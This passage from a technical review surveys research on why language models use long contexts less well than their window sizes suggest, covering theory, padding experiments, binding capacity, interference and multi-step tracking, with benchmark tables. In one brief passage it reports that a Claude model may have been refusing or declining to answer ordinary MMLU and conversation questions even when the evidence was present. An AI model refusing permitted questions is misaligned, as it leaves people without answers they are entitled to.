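A model has a fixed number of layers, but a chain of dependent steps can be any length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes the consequences of this mismatch. Earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that everything a transformer can compute in one pass belongs to TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ excludes some kinds of state tracking and deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed network.

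Suppose five engineers each hold one of five on-call slots, and a file records a long series of swaps between them. Each swap changes the arrangement left by the previous ones. To work out who holds each slot now, a reader has to account for every swap in the right order. Amendments that replace an old value are easier to track because only the latest one matters.

The rota has 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough to carry the current one across any cut in the input. Tracking the rota is therefore BAPO-easy, yet it lies outside TC⁰ under the usual assumptions. The majority question is BAPO-hard, but a single gate of the kind used in TC⁰ circuits can answer it. So the amount of information that must cross a cut and the number of steps that must happen in order are separate obstacles for a model.

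Written reasoning supplies the missing steps, and longer reasoning supplies more of them. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that a number of steps logarithmic in the input length would help with. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, includes a stricter result for ordinary softmax attention, that so few steps leave a model inside TC⁰. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, a model can track any system with a fixed set of states, such as the rota. If it grows as the square of the input length, the model can settle the network question, and with any polynomial number of steps it can solve every problem that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. These results assume slightly idealised transformers. For a 100,000-token file, the logarithmic, linear and quadratic cases would take about 17 steps, 100,000 steps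 and 10 billion steps, ignoring constant factors.

Extra width does not help with this limit, since TC⁰ already allows circuits to get wider as inputs grow, but extra depth does, and a little may be enough. *Attention at Absolute Zero* describes a design that runs the same layers repeatedly, doubling the length of the routes it can cover each time, so 20 repetitions would cover routes of about a million roads. Other methods of searching a network cannot double their reach this way, and the number of repetitions they need grows with the input.

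Peng and colleagues, who derive a related limit for several kinds of logic puzzle, call such results "mere warnings". They note that these limits apply only when the chain is longer than roughly the logarithm of the input, which is about 17 for a 100,000-token file. The restart order has a depth of only six to eight, so this theory does not explain the error if a current model gets it wrong.

### Distances that training rarely covers

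An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* that models get too little training in connecting distant tokens. This may explain some of the gap between window length and effective length without any limit on what transformers can compute.

Part of the reason is that a text contains fewer distant pairs of tokens than close ones. A text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair that is 2,047 tokens apart. Even if every training text filled the window, only about a quarter of all pairs would be more than half a window apart. Many texts are shorter, which widens the imbalance. In SlimPajama, a large public collection of training text, fewer than 20 percent of pairs were at least half a 2,048-token window apart, and fewer than 5 percent were at least three-quarters apart.

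An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on sequences of 2,000 tokens and the other on sequences of 4,000. They defined effective length as the longest input in which a model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer sequences reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But the models' progress was nearly identical when An and colleagues compared them by how often a given distance between tokens had appeared in their training.

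STRING changes how existing models label distance without changing their weights. It drops the longest third of the distance labels and reuses shorter ones that were more common in training. In a 128,000-token window, for example, a token 120,000 positions back gets the label for about 76,000. On RULER, a set of 13 artificial long-context tasks, this raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B from 66.6 to 81.7 and that of Qwen2 72B from 53.7 to 84.6. Both models must already have had much of the necessary ability, since they received no further training.

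The gains varied by task. On the RULER task of tracing a variable through a series of assignments, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 59.2 to 95.6 out of 100. On tasks that require gathering information from the whole text, it rose only from 39.8 to 50.0, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B barely improved. So for the Llama models, unfamiliar distances explain much of the difficulty in following links but less of the difficulty in combining many items.

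In this account, unlike in the theorems, the limit comes from how developers train models, so more layers or width would not directly fix it. Written reasoning might help a little, because it repeats a distant fact close to where the model uses it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the argument, in which the amount that training can change the attention between two positions is limited by how often that pair contributes to training and how long training lasts. More training at long distances should therefore loosen the limit. An and colleagues studied models from 2024 and earlier, and developers may since have added much of that training. Outsiders can seldom check, because even the makers of open models rarely disclose their training data.

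## Experiments that lengthen the input but keep the task the same

An engineer could give a model only the billing entry and ask for billing's timeout, then ask again with 30,000 tokens of unrelated meeting minutes around the entry. The question, the evidence and the load stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the added text. The model might miss the entry, mistake a similar line for it, or find it but reason less well. Researchers try to separate these causes by changing the text they add. Because the load never changes, these experiments can't test Byrnes's prediction about linked facts.

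### Early tests

Greg Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test (2023) hid one sentence in a long series of essays and asked the model about it. Nelson Liu and colleagues then reported in *Lost in the Middle* (2024) that models of the time, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, used evidence best when it was at the start or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle, as *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) recounts. RULER followed in April 2024 with more varied tasks. Leading models now score almost perfectly on the needle test, and GPT-4o's scores on two RULER question-answering tasks fell by only 2 and 8 points as the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Results on the weakness in the middle are mixed. A 2025 test of 18 models found that position had no notable effect on a simple search, but *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that three models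 still used evidence in the middle least, in inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

### Padding between the evidence and the question

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a longer input hurts a model's performance even when the model can find everything it needs. They put each problem's evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens between them. The problems were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU), short programming exercises (HumanEval), and a made-up task of adding three of 50 listed variables.

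In separate runs, the models had to copy out the evidence and the question, and a single wrong token counted as failure. Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly with 30,000 tokens of essays in between, as many as without the essays, but its accuracy at answering them fell from 63.2 to 39.0 percent. The copying test is less convincing for the other open model, Mistral 7B, because its exact copies of MMLU problems fell by 28.9 points, more than its accuracy did. The 30,000 tokens also nearly fill Mistral's context window.

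Du and colleagues then made the padding less distracting. They replaced the essays with whitespace, and in another version put the whitespace before the evidence so that the evidence and question were adjacent. Finally, they masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the positions of the evidence and question 30,000 tokens apart. The table shows the change in accuracy at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points.

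| Model and task | Score without padding | Essays between | Whitespace between | Whitespace before both | Masked tokens between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, mathematics | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, programming | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
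| Mistral, mathematics | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Each experiment ran only once, and the scores without padding varied by up to six points between versions, so small differences mean little. Still, accuracy fell in every case, usually least when the evidence was next to the question, so distance seems to cause part of the loss. This fits An and colleagues' argument that models get too little training in connecting distant tokens, as Du and colleagues point out. The loss of 7 to 20 points when the whitespace came first is this experiment's closest estimate of the effect of length alone.

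The three commercial models did much better, though Du and colleagues lengthened their inputs only with whitespace and did not check whether they could copy the evidence. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables perfectly at every length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini gained 6 on mathematics and lost 4 on MMLU. But a Claude Sonnet model fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent on MMLU. That is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so the model may have been refusing or answering in the wrong form. The paper's headline range of losses, 13.9 to 85 percent, comes from the two small open models.

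### Reciting the evidence first

If extra text lowers accuracy even after a model has found the evidence, removing that text should help. Du and colleagues had models copy out the relevant passages, then started a fresh prompt containing only those passages and the question. When the original input was padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. The score also rose when there was no padding, from 70.6 to 76.2 percent, so not all of the gain came from shortening the input.

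GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on the RULER questions but nothing on the easier of the two tasks at 128,000 tokens. Reciting works only if the model copies the right passages. To find billing's timeout, it needs to copy only one line, but to work out the restart order, it would have to identify which amendments matter before it started copying.

*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that models were less accurate on long mathematics problems at 64,000 tokens when their reasoning repeated more of the input word for word. Some of the smaller models used up their token allowance by copying. However, copying may not have caused the lower accuracy, because harder problems may lead models to copy more.

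### Is the padding really neutral?

Whitespace and masked tokens may lower accuracy for reasons other than the length they add. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answered correctly at least 96 percent of the time when the filler was up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell to about 50 percent, probably because masking leaves a gap in the position labels unlike anything in training.

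On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1 percent without padding and 57.5 percent with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text. It scored 53.9 percent with masked text and 36.0 percent with whitespace. Thousands of consecutive spaces are also unusual input for a model, so Du and colleagues probably overestimated the effect of length in some of their tests. Their results with essays don't have this problem, although essays can distract the model. Liu's MMLU test with visible text stops at about 4,000 tokens, and looking up a code requires no reasoning, so length may still affect reasoning at 30,000 tokens.

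Liu also filled the text with other statements about secret codes, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at 8,000 tokens and above. But at 32,000 tokens, about 50 of the added statements on average gave the river a different code, and nothing showed which one was right, so a person would have had to guess too. When all the other codes belonged to other things, the five models Liu tested were right at least 97 percent of the time, but those texts had at most 2,048 tokens.

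The share of attention that went to the right statement predicted the models' losses much better than length did. This result is expected under the theory of attention dilution, but Liu did not alter the attention to see whether accuracy changed.

### When the question gives no words to search for

Liu's question repeats most of the statement that answers it, so a model can search for matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes this overlap. For example, a long text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. To recognise the right line, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

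Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* repository lists the percentage of correct answers for models released up to mid-2025. The short texts have at most 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Short texts | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 91.7 | 84.9 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 95.7 | 81.6 | 69.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.7 | 74.5 | 48.4 | 38.0 | not tested |
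| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 77.6 | 45.7 | 29.8 | not tested |

The models answered most of the same questions correctly in short texts, so a lack of knowledge about Finnish museums can't explain the decline. GPT-4.1 has a window of a million tokens, but its effective length, the longest input at which it kept at least 85 percent of its short-text score, was 16,000 tokens. More parameters did not reliably help. At 32,000 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 43.2 percent, slightly better than the 405-billion-parameter version.

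On the ten hardest pairs of question and evidence, asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step raised its score from 55.5 to 73.0 percent at 4,000 tokens, but only from 8.9 to 10.1 percent at 32,000. Reasoning helps little if the model has not found the line about Yuki. Models trained to reason at length did better, but OpenAI's o3 still fell from 100 percent in short texts to 58.5 percent at 32,000 tokens.

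The decline depends heavily on how hard the evidence is to recognise. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the small open model Qwen3-4B's score on NoLiMa fell from 30.6 percent at 4,000 tokens to 4.0 percent at 32,000. Over the same lengths, its score on a question-answering task from RULER fell only from 85.2 to 75.4 percent.

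### Text that resembles the evidence

Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, ran the 18-model test mentioned above. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) describe it in *Context Rot*, which shares its title with Lee's article. Chroma benefits if customers believe long prompts work badly, but it published its code, and the decline it found is consistent with NoLiMa's results.

One question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. The distractors included advice from a professor, the classmate's worst advice, and a tip from the classmate that the narrator no longer believed. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effects were larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often confidently gave a wrong one.

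Accuracy declined with length even without distractors, and it declined faster when the question and the evidence were less alike in meaning. All 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays, and Hong and colleagues do not know why.

They also tested 306 questions about earlier conversations, giving the models either the full record of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant part, about 300 tokens. All the model families did much better with the short version. Turning on reasoning raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. Claude lost some points by declining to answer when the dates it needed were in the text. This comparison is closer to ordinary use than the needle tests, but it cannot separate the effect of length from that of interference, because the full records contain both irrelevant text and near matches.

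*UNREAL* (2026) adds either passages found by a search for relevant text or the same number of random passages to NoLiMa questions, with the right passage always present. The passages found by search did more harm, and the difference grew as more were added.

### Questions that need two facts

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, tested models on SQuAD, whose questions can be answered from a single passage, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one. They took up to 256 tokens around each answer and added passages from other questions until the input reached 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1's score fell from 63.5 to 57.0 percent on SQuAD and from 57.5 to 30.5 percent on HotpotQA. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini lost 2.5 points on SQuAD and 24.5 on HotpotQA.

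A fall of 27 points within 2,048 tokens is surprising for a model that still scored 91.7 percent on NoLiMa at 4,000. The experiment's design may explain some of the drop. The 256 tokens always contained the answer but not necessarily the other fact, so some questions may have been impossible to work out without guessing at any length. A model can often guess correctly in a short passage because there are few names to choose from, but each added passage brings more names and makes guessing harder. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that padding interferes with combining facts.

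### Models of 2026

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of questions from four benchmarks, with the models' reasoning off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.5's average score changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score changed by 0.2 points or less on three benchmarks but fell by 5.9 on short factual questions. Mistral Large 3 lost 3.6 points on a harder version of MMLU.

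These averages stayed steady because some questions improved while others got worse. On the harder MMLU, scores on the tenth of questions with the largest drops fell by an average of 10 points for GPT-5.5 and 26 points for GPT-5.4, after Zhang and colleagues subtracted their estimate of random variation. Different models got worse on different questions, so a developer could not easily predict which ones to double-check. More reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. This instability matters more for an agent that takes hundreds of steps than for a single look-up, because the agent may build on a wrong answer.

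In the most similar test by Du and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B lost 13 points on MMLU when about 11,000 tokens of whitespace came before the evidence. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is loose because the padding and questions differ, but length alone seems to hurt the leading models of 2026 far less than it hurt this small model from 2024. This may not hold for much longer inputs, since 10,000 tokens is only one percent of a million-token window.

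Length alone therefore probably explains little of the gap for leading models at moderate lengths, and more of it for small models. Commercial models' scores fell more when the evidence was hard to recognise or the surrounding text resembled it. For example, GPT-4.1's score on NoLiMa, where each question depends on a single line of the text, fell 17 points by 32,000 tokens.

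## Experiments that add linked facts and compare model sizes

A model that can find any single line in a text may still fail at the same length when the answer depends on a chain of changes. Verma gave Qwen3-8B three tasks in inputs of about 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, with 30 trials at each length. The tasks were to find four planted strings, to name the most common words by counting across the whole text, and to follow a variable through six updates, each dependent on the one before.

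Qwen3-8B found the strings in every trial at every length. It named the common words in 29 of 30 trials at 2,000 tokens and 27 of 30 at 28,000. On six-step tracking it was right in all 30 trials at 2,000 tokens, but in only 9 at 16,000 and 10 at 28,000. (Verma left out the tracking result for 8,000 tokens because two summaries of the raw data disagreed.)

Two larger models from the same family, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, made no mistakes on the tracking task at any of these lengths. With 30 trials, a score of 9 is consistent with a true accuracy between 17 and 48 percent, and a perfect score with anything above about 89 percent, so chance can't explain the difference. Factors other than parameter count could also matter. Qwen3.5-9B is barely larger than Qwen3-8B but has a different design and newer training, and it also scored 30 out of 30 at every length.

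Verma's three tasks had the same lengths but different generators and scoring rules, and the load within each task never changed. The results therefore show that the operation affects performance, but not how much each extra fact reduces it. Adding facts without changing anything else is difficult. In Verma's first version of the retrieval test, the model appeared to do much better with eight strings (85 percent) than with four (25 percent), because the program had placed more of the eight near the end of the text.

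### How many bindings a model can recall

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many entity-task pairs a model can track without mixing them up. Their prompts list K entities, each followed by a one-token task, and the model must then name the task of one entity chosen at random. A random guess is right 4 percent of the time.

Each model's results are summarised by its K₅₀. This is the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway from the model's score on a single pair to the level of guessing. If a model recalls a single pair 96 percent of the time and guessing is right 4 percent of the time, its K₅₀ is the number of pairs at which recall drops to 50 percent.

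Across 11 open models with at most 3 billion parameters, capacity followed a power law:

K₅₀ = cN^0.82

N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies capacity by 2^0.82, or about 1.8, so a model would need about 2.3 times as many parameters to double its capacity. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies capacity by about 6.6.

The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.73, meaning that size accounts for 73 percent of the variation in the logarithm of capacity. The confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so doubling the parameters could multiply capacity by anything from 1.6 to 2.4. The formula gives a K₅₀ of about 13 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but OPT-1.3B reached 38. Ravulapalli and Chadha had to leave a twelfth model, OLMo-2-1B, out of the fit because its K₅₀ was unknown. It had not fallen to its halfway point at 64 pairs,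 the largest load in the test, although the formula gives about 11 for a billion parameters.

The halfway point is also a lenient standard. Working out the restart order in the project file, for example, requires seven passages. If a model recalls each passage 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right about 70 percent of the time. If the errors are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 65 to 95 percent, by a bound that Ravulapalli and Chadha derive.

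### Size against training

A second set of measurements complicates the power law. It covers 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters but uses a coarser measure, the smallest tested number of pairs at which recall is below the halfway point. This measure cannot exceed 24.

Pythia, a family of research models designed for comparing sizes, scored 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 at 410 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. If the power law held over that range, capacity would have grown about sixteenfold. The newer Qwen2.5 models improved from 3 to 10 to 24 as they grew from 0.5 to 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 16.

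The training recipe (data, architecture and training method) seemed to matter more than size. The median score was 3 for models with recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. The groups overlap, since the older OPT-6.7B scored 24 and the newer OLMoE scored only 6. Further training to follow instructions did not change the score of the OLMo-2 model tested, which was 16 at every stage.

Yet among the small models behind the power law, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no detectable effect of training recipe after controlling for size. That comparison is weak because only three of the 11 models had newer recipes, and the excluded OLMo-2-1B would have been a fourth, with a very high capacity. The two sets of measurements also differ for individual models. For example, OPT-1.3B scored 10 on the coarser measure, about a quarter of its K₅₀.

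Training on the task itself can have a large effect. A transformer with only 5 million parameters learned to handle about 3.7 pairs, where the power law would predict 0.14. The ratio means little, because the two numbers measure different things and a capacity below one pair makes no sense. But even a tiny model can evidently keep several pairs apart when trained to do so. Among runs that succeeded, doubling the number of pairs took four to six times as many training steps.

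Each entity receives one task and keeps it, so the experiment tests binding but not state tracking. Adding pairs also lengthens the text, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of load and length. Unrelated text also disrupts these models more than it does the best current ones. With eight pairs, eight of the models recalled between 27 and 96 percent correctly, but after 256 tokens of unrelated filler the range was 10 to 31 percent. GPT-5.5's average scores barely changed after 10,000 tokens of nonsense words.

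### When old values stay in the text

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested what happens as outdated values, like login's original entry in the project file, accumulate. Their prompts listed 46 categories, such as tools or landforms, and gave each a new value between 3 and 400 times, with the updates for different categories shuffled together. The model had to report the latest value in each category. A person with the text on paper could do this by searching backwards from the end.

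Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. With few updates, models that answered wrongly tended to give a value from just before the latest one. With more updates, they gave much older values, and eventually some that appeared nowhere in the text. Telling them to ignore the earlier values hardly helped. Longer values also made the task harder. With 20 updates per category, switching from one-word to ten-word values brought every model's accuracy below 40 percent.

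Each extra update also lengthened the text, so Wang and Sun ran another version at a constant length. All 46 categories received 125 updates, or 350 in a second set of trials, and only the number of categories in the question changed. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories, but fewer than 5 percent of its answers were correct when it was asked about all 46.

This result fits Byrnes's prediction that accuracy would fall as the load rose in a text of fixed length. But nothing links the 46 values to one another, so a model could in principle search for each one separately as it wrote its answer. The load in the strict sense therefore hardly changed. Wang and Sun attribute the fall to a limited capacity for resisting interference, which all the categories in the question share. They compare this capacity to human working memory, but they did not look inside the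 models for a cause.

Among 30 open models, size class significantly predicted this resistance (p = 0.005), but the length of the context window did not (p = 0.886). Together, the two explained only 26 percent of the variation between models. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, did no better than ordinary models with a similar total number of parameters, and often did only as well as much smaller ones. The number of parameters used for each token may therefore matter more than the total.

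Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models and reached a different conclusion about size. Size explained 49 percent of the variation in resistance to retroactive interference, in which new values disrupt the recall of old ones. It explained only 6 percent for proactive interference, in which old values disrupt the recall of new ones, and that result was not statistically significant. Proactive interference impaired every model more than retroactive interference did.

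The interference in the project file is proactive, meaning that older values interfere with recalling the latest one, which a reader of amendments needs. Wang and Sun found that larger models resist this interference somewhat better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no reliable benefit from size, so adding parameters alone may not be enough to stop a model from using login's old entry.

### Keeping a running total

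Many changes require calculating a new value from the old one rather than just replacing it, as when an amendment adds ten seconds to billing's timeout. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* draws a similar distinction between holding items and manipulating them, and raises the possibility that manipulation could limit a model even when its context window preserves every item perfectly.

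*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation with a simple scoring game. Three people start with some points, a numbered list adds, removes or transfers points, and the model has to give one person's final score. In the main version, 18 models had to answer with a single number in at most 16 tokens, which left almost no room to show their working. They correctly answered 84.9 percent of single-step sums, but only 31.7 percent of questions with three to seven updates and 0.8 percent of those with 100.

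The order of the changes doesn't affect the final score, so these questions don't need the long serial chain that the on-call rota does. Neither a fixed number of layers nor the amount of text is an obvious explanation for the failures. In a separate test, Hou and colleagues redirected the relevant changes to other people, so the scores in question stayed the same. Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 of 60 such questions correctly, compared with 4 of 60 when the changes did affect those scores. GPT-5.2 answered all of them correctly in both versions, even with its reasoning off.

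Format accounts for part of the low average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 on the main questions because it hit the 16-token limit every time, but it scored 60 out of 60 with a 512-token limit. Hou and colleagues then asked all the models to write out their steps, also with the higher limit, and average accuracy rose to 88.0 percent. For each model, the table shows the number of correct answers to the 60 questions with three to seven updates.

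| Model | Number only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 60 |
| Falcon3 1B | 2 | 21 |
| Falcon3 3B | 2 | 59 |
| Falcon3 7B | 17 | 60 |
| Falcon3 10B | 20 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 60 |

Without written steps, larger models usually did better, although Falcon3 3B's score is misleadingly low because it hit the token limit on 54 questions. Written steps removed nearly all of the difference between models above 3 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B did about as well with written steps as GPT-5.2 did without. The two 1-billion-parameter models failed about two-thirds of the questions even with written steps, so a model apparently needs some minimum skill for written steps to be enough.

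Hou and colleagues tested written steps only on the questions with three to seven updates. The scores on those questions are too close to perfect to show where the larger models would start to fail.

### Following a plan for hundreds of steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested much longer chains in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and give the new total without writing out any reasoning. The prompt supplied both the facts and the plan, so any failure had to come from carrying out the plan.

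All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, a model would have an even chance of completing about 69. Larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, with no sign that the gains were shrinking. A test of single steps would have missed most of this improvement. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

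Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When all the earlier totals were correct, accuracy was still lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so the longer context itself accounted for some of the decline. Inserting wrong totals lowered accuracy further, and inserting more of them lowered it more. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make new mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, even when it is scored only on whether it added the latest number correctly. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning.

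Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and they could carry out many more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These results support Greenblatt's argument, which depends on models fixing their mistakes instead of compounding them.

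GPT-5's 2,100 steps are evidence of reliability over a long chain, but weaker evidence that models can manage complexity. However long the chain becomes, the model needs only the current total and one dictionary entry at any moment, much as in the lists of steps that a LessWrong commenter described. A model could therefore be reliable over a long chain without being able to use many linked facts together.

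### Adding steps and text separately

A real file makes a model do more work and also surrounds the useful facts with similar ones. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the two independently. Its program generates school-style arithmetic problems from networks of quantities, each defined in terms of others. The number of operations in the shortest solution sets a problem's difficulty.

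The program lengthens a problem by adding quantities that depend on the useful ones but never affect the answer. In the project file, an equivalent would be a line giving the test server's timeout as twice billing's, when the question is about billing. Search software could separate the useful statements from ordinary padding, but not from this kind.

With no filler, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, staying close to perfect for problems with few operations, then dropping steeply and levelling off near zero. On the hardest type of problem, Llama 3.1 first fell below 50 percent at 6 operations with 8 billion parameters and at 15 with 70 billion. Qwen2.5 did so at 7 operations with 7 billion parameters and at 21 with 72 billion. In both families, the larger model had about nine or ten times as many parameters and reached this threshold at 2.5 to 3 times as many operations. If every doubling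 of size raised the number of operations by the same percentage, the increase would be 35 to 40 percent per doubling, compared with about 80 percent for the number of pairs in Ravulapalli and Chadha's power law.

Reasoning made a larger difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same number of parameters, but V3's accuracy fell below half at 24 operations and R1's at 100.

Filler lowered the score of every model that Zhou and colleagues tested with it. Each score below is the area under the model's accuracy curve, averaged over three types of problem, so a model that can handle more operations scores higher. The last column is calculated from the others.

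| Model | No filler | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Loss by 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 618 | 184 | 150 | 109 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,542 | 479 | 395 | 356 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 764 | 248 | 212 | 196 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2,187 | 927 | 682 | 564 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 | 71% |

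Within each family, the larger model scored higher at every length but lost nearly the same proportion of its score as the smaller one, so the extra parameters gave little or no extra protection against the filler. DeepSeek-V3 had the best score in the table without filler but scored below Llama 3.1 70B at 32,000 tokens, so a model's score on short problems is a poor guide to how it will do on long ones.

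Another way to use more computation is to let a model try each problem repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues did this with two small models and found that each doubling of the number of attempts raised the score by about the same amount. Steady gains therefore required exponentially more computation, and the gains were smallest on the problems with the most operations. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that combining several answers from one model did not reproduce the gains from using a larger model. Long reasoning seems to help because each step can build on the last, which is not possible with separate attempts.

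### From small models to the largest

Whether larger models seem to improve gradually depends partly on how performance falls as the number of items grows. In the binding experiment, recall declined smoothly as pairs were added. The models Wang and Sun tested also declined smoothly as updates were added in shuffled order. When the updates came in a strict order, the same models stayed nearly perfect up to some number of updates and then collapsed. Larger models in a family collapsed later. A test that uses only one number of updates may therefore show no progress as models grow, until one is large enough to handle that number.

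The jump between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on Verma's tracking task might be an example. The power law for pairs cannot account for it. Going from 8 to 14 billion parameters would multiply capacity by about 1.6. Even with the steepest curve that Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted, that would raise a score of 30 percent only to about 50 percent, but Qwen3-14B was right every time. Either accuracy falls much more sharply in tracking than in recall, or the two models differ in more than size.

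In most comparisons within a model family, larger models do better. Pythia is the clearest exception, and it is an old family. Perhaps extra parameters improve binding only when binding helps predict the training data, but no experiment here varied size and training data independently.

Extending the power law to the largest models would be guesswork. With an exponent of 0.82, capacity grows by a factor of about 117 from 3 billion parameters to a trillion. The ends of the exponent's confidence interval give factors of 50 and 1,430, and the Pythia results suggest that capacity could barely increase. Companies also seldom publish the parameter counts of their leading models.

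Few of these experiments test a reasoning model with a heavy load in a long text, the combination that matters most to the dispute. Wang and Sun left reasoning models out of their analysis of model size because most runs were too slow to finish, and Zhou and colleagues left them out of the tests with filler because of the cost. Reasoning produced the largest gains in this group of experiments, but mostly on inputs with little to confuse the model.

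The results give mixed support to Ruthenis's claim that longer horizons need steeply rising computation. Developers often increase training data in proportion to model size, so training computation grows with the square of model size. On that assumption, doubling the number of pairs would take about five times as much training computation, and doubling the number of operations in Zhou and colleagues' problems would take roughly 19 to 27 times as much. These increases are large, but the growth is not exponential. DeepSeek-R1 handled four times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3 with no extra parameters, though it used more computation on each answer.

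Byrnes could accept nearly all of these results. The tests use random values, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training, and reasoning models still did well on several of them. But the rules are very familiar, such as adding a number, replacing a value or looking up a word. None of these experiments includes connections that are themselves new to the model, where Byrnes expects the most trouble.

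## Studies of reasoning over long documents

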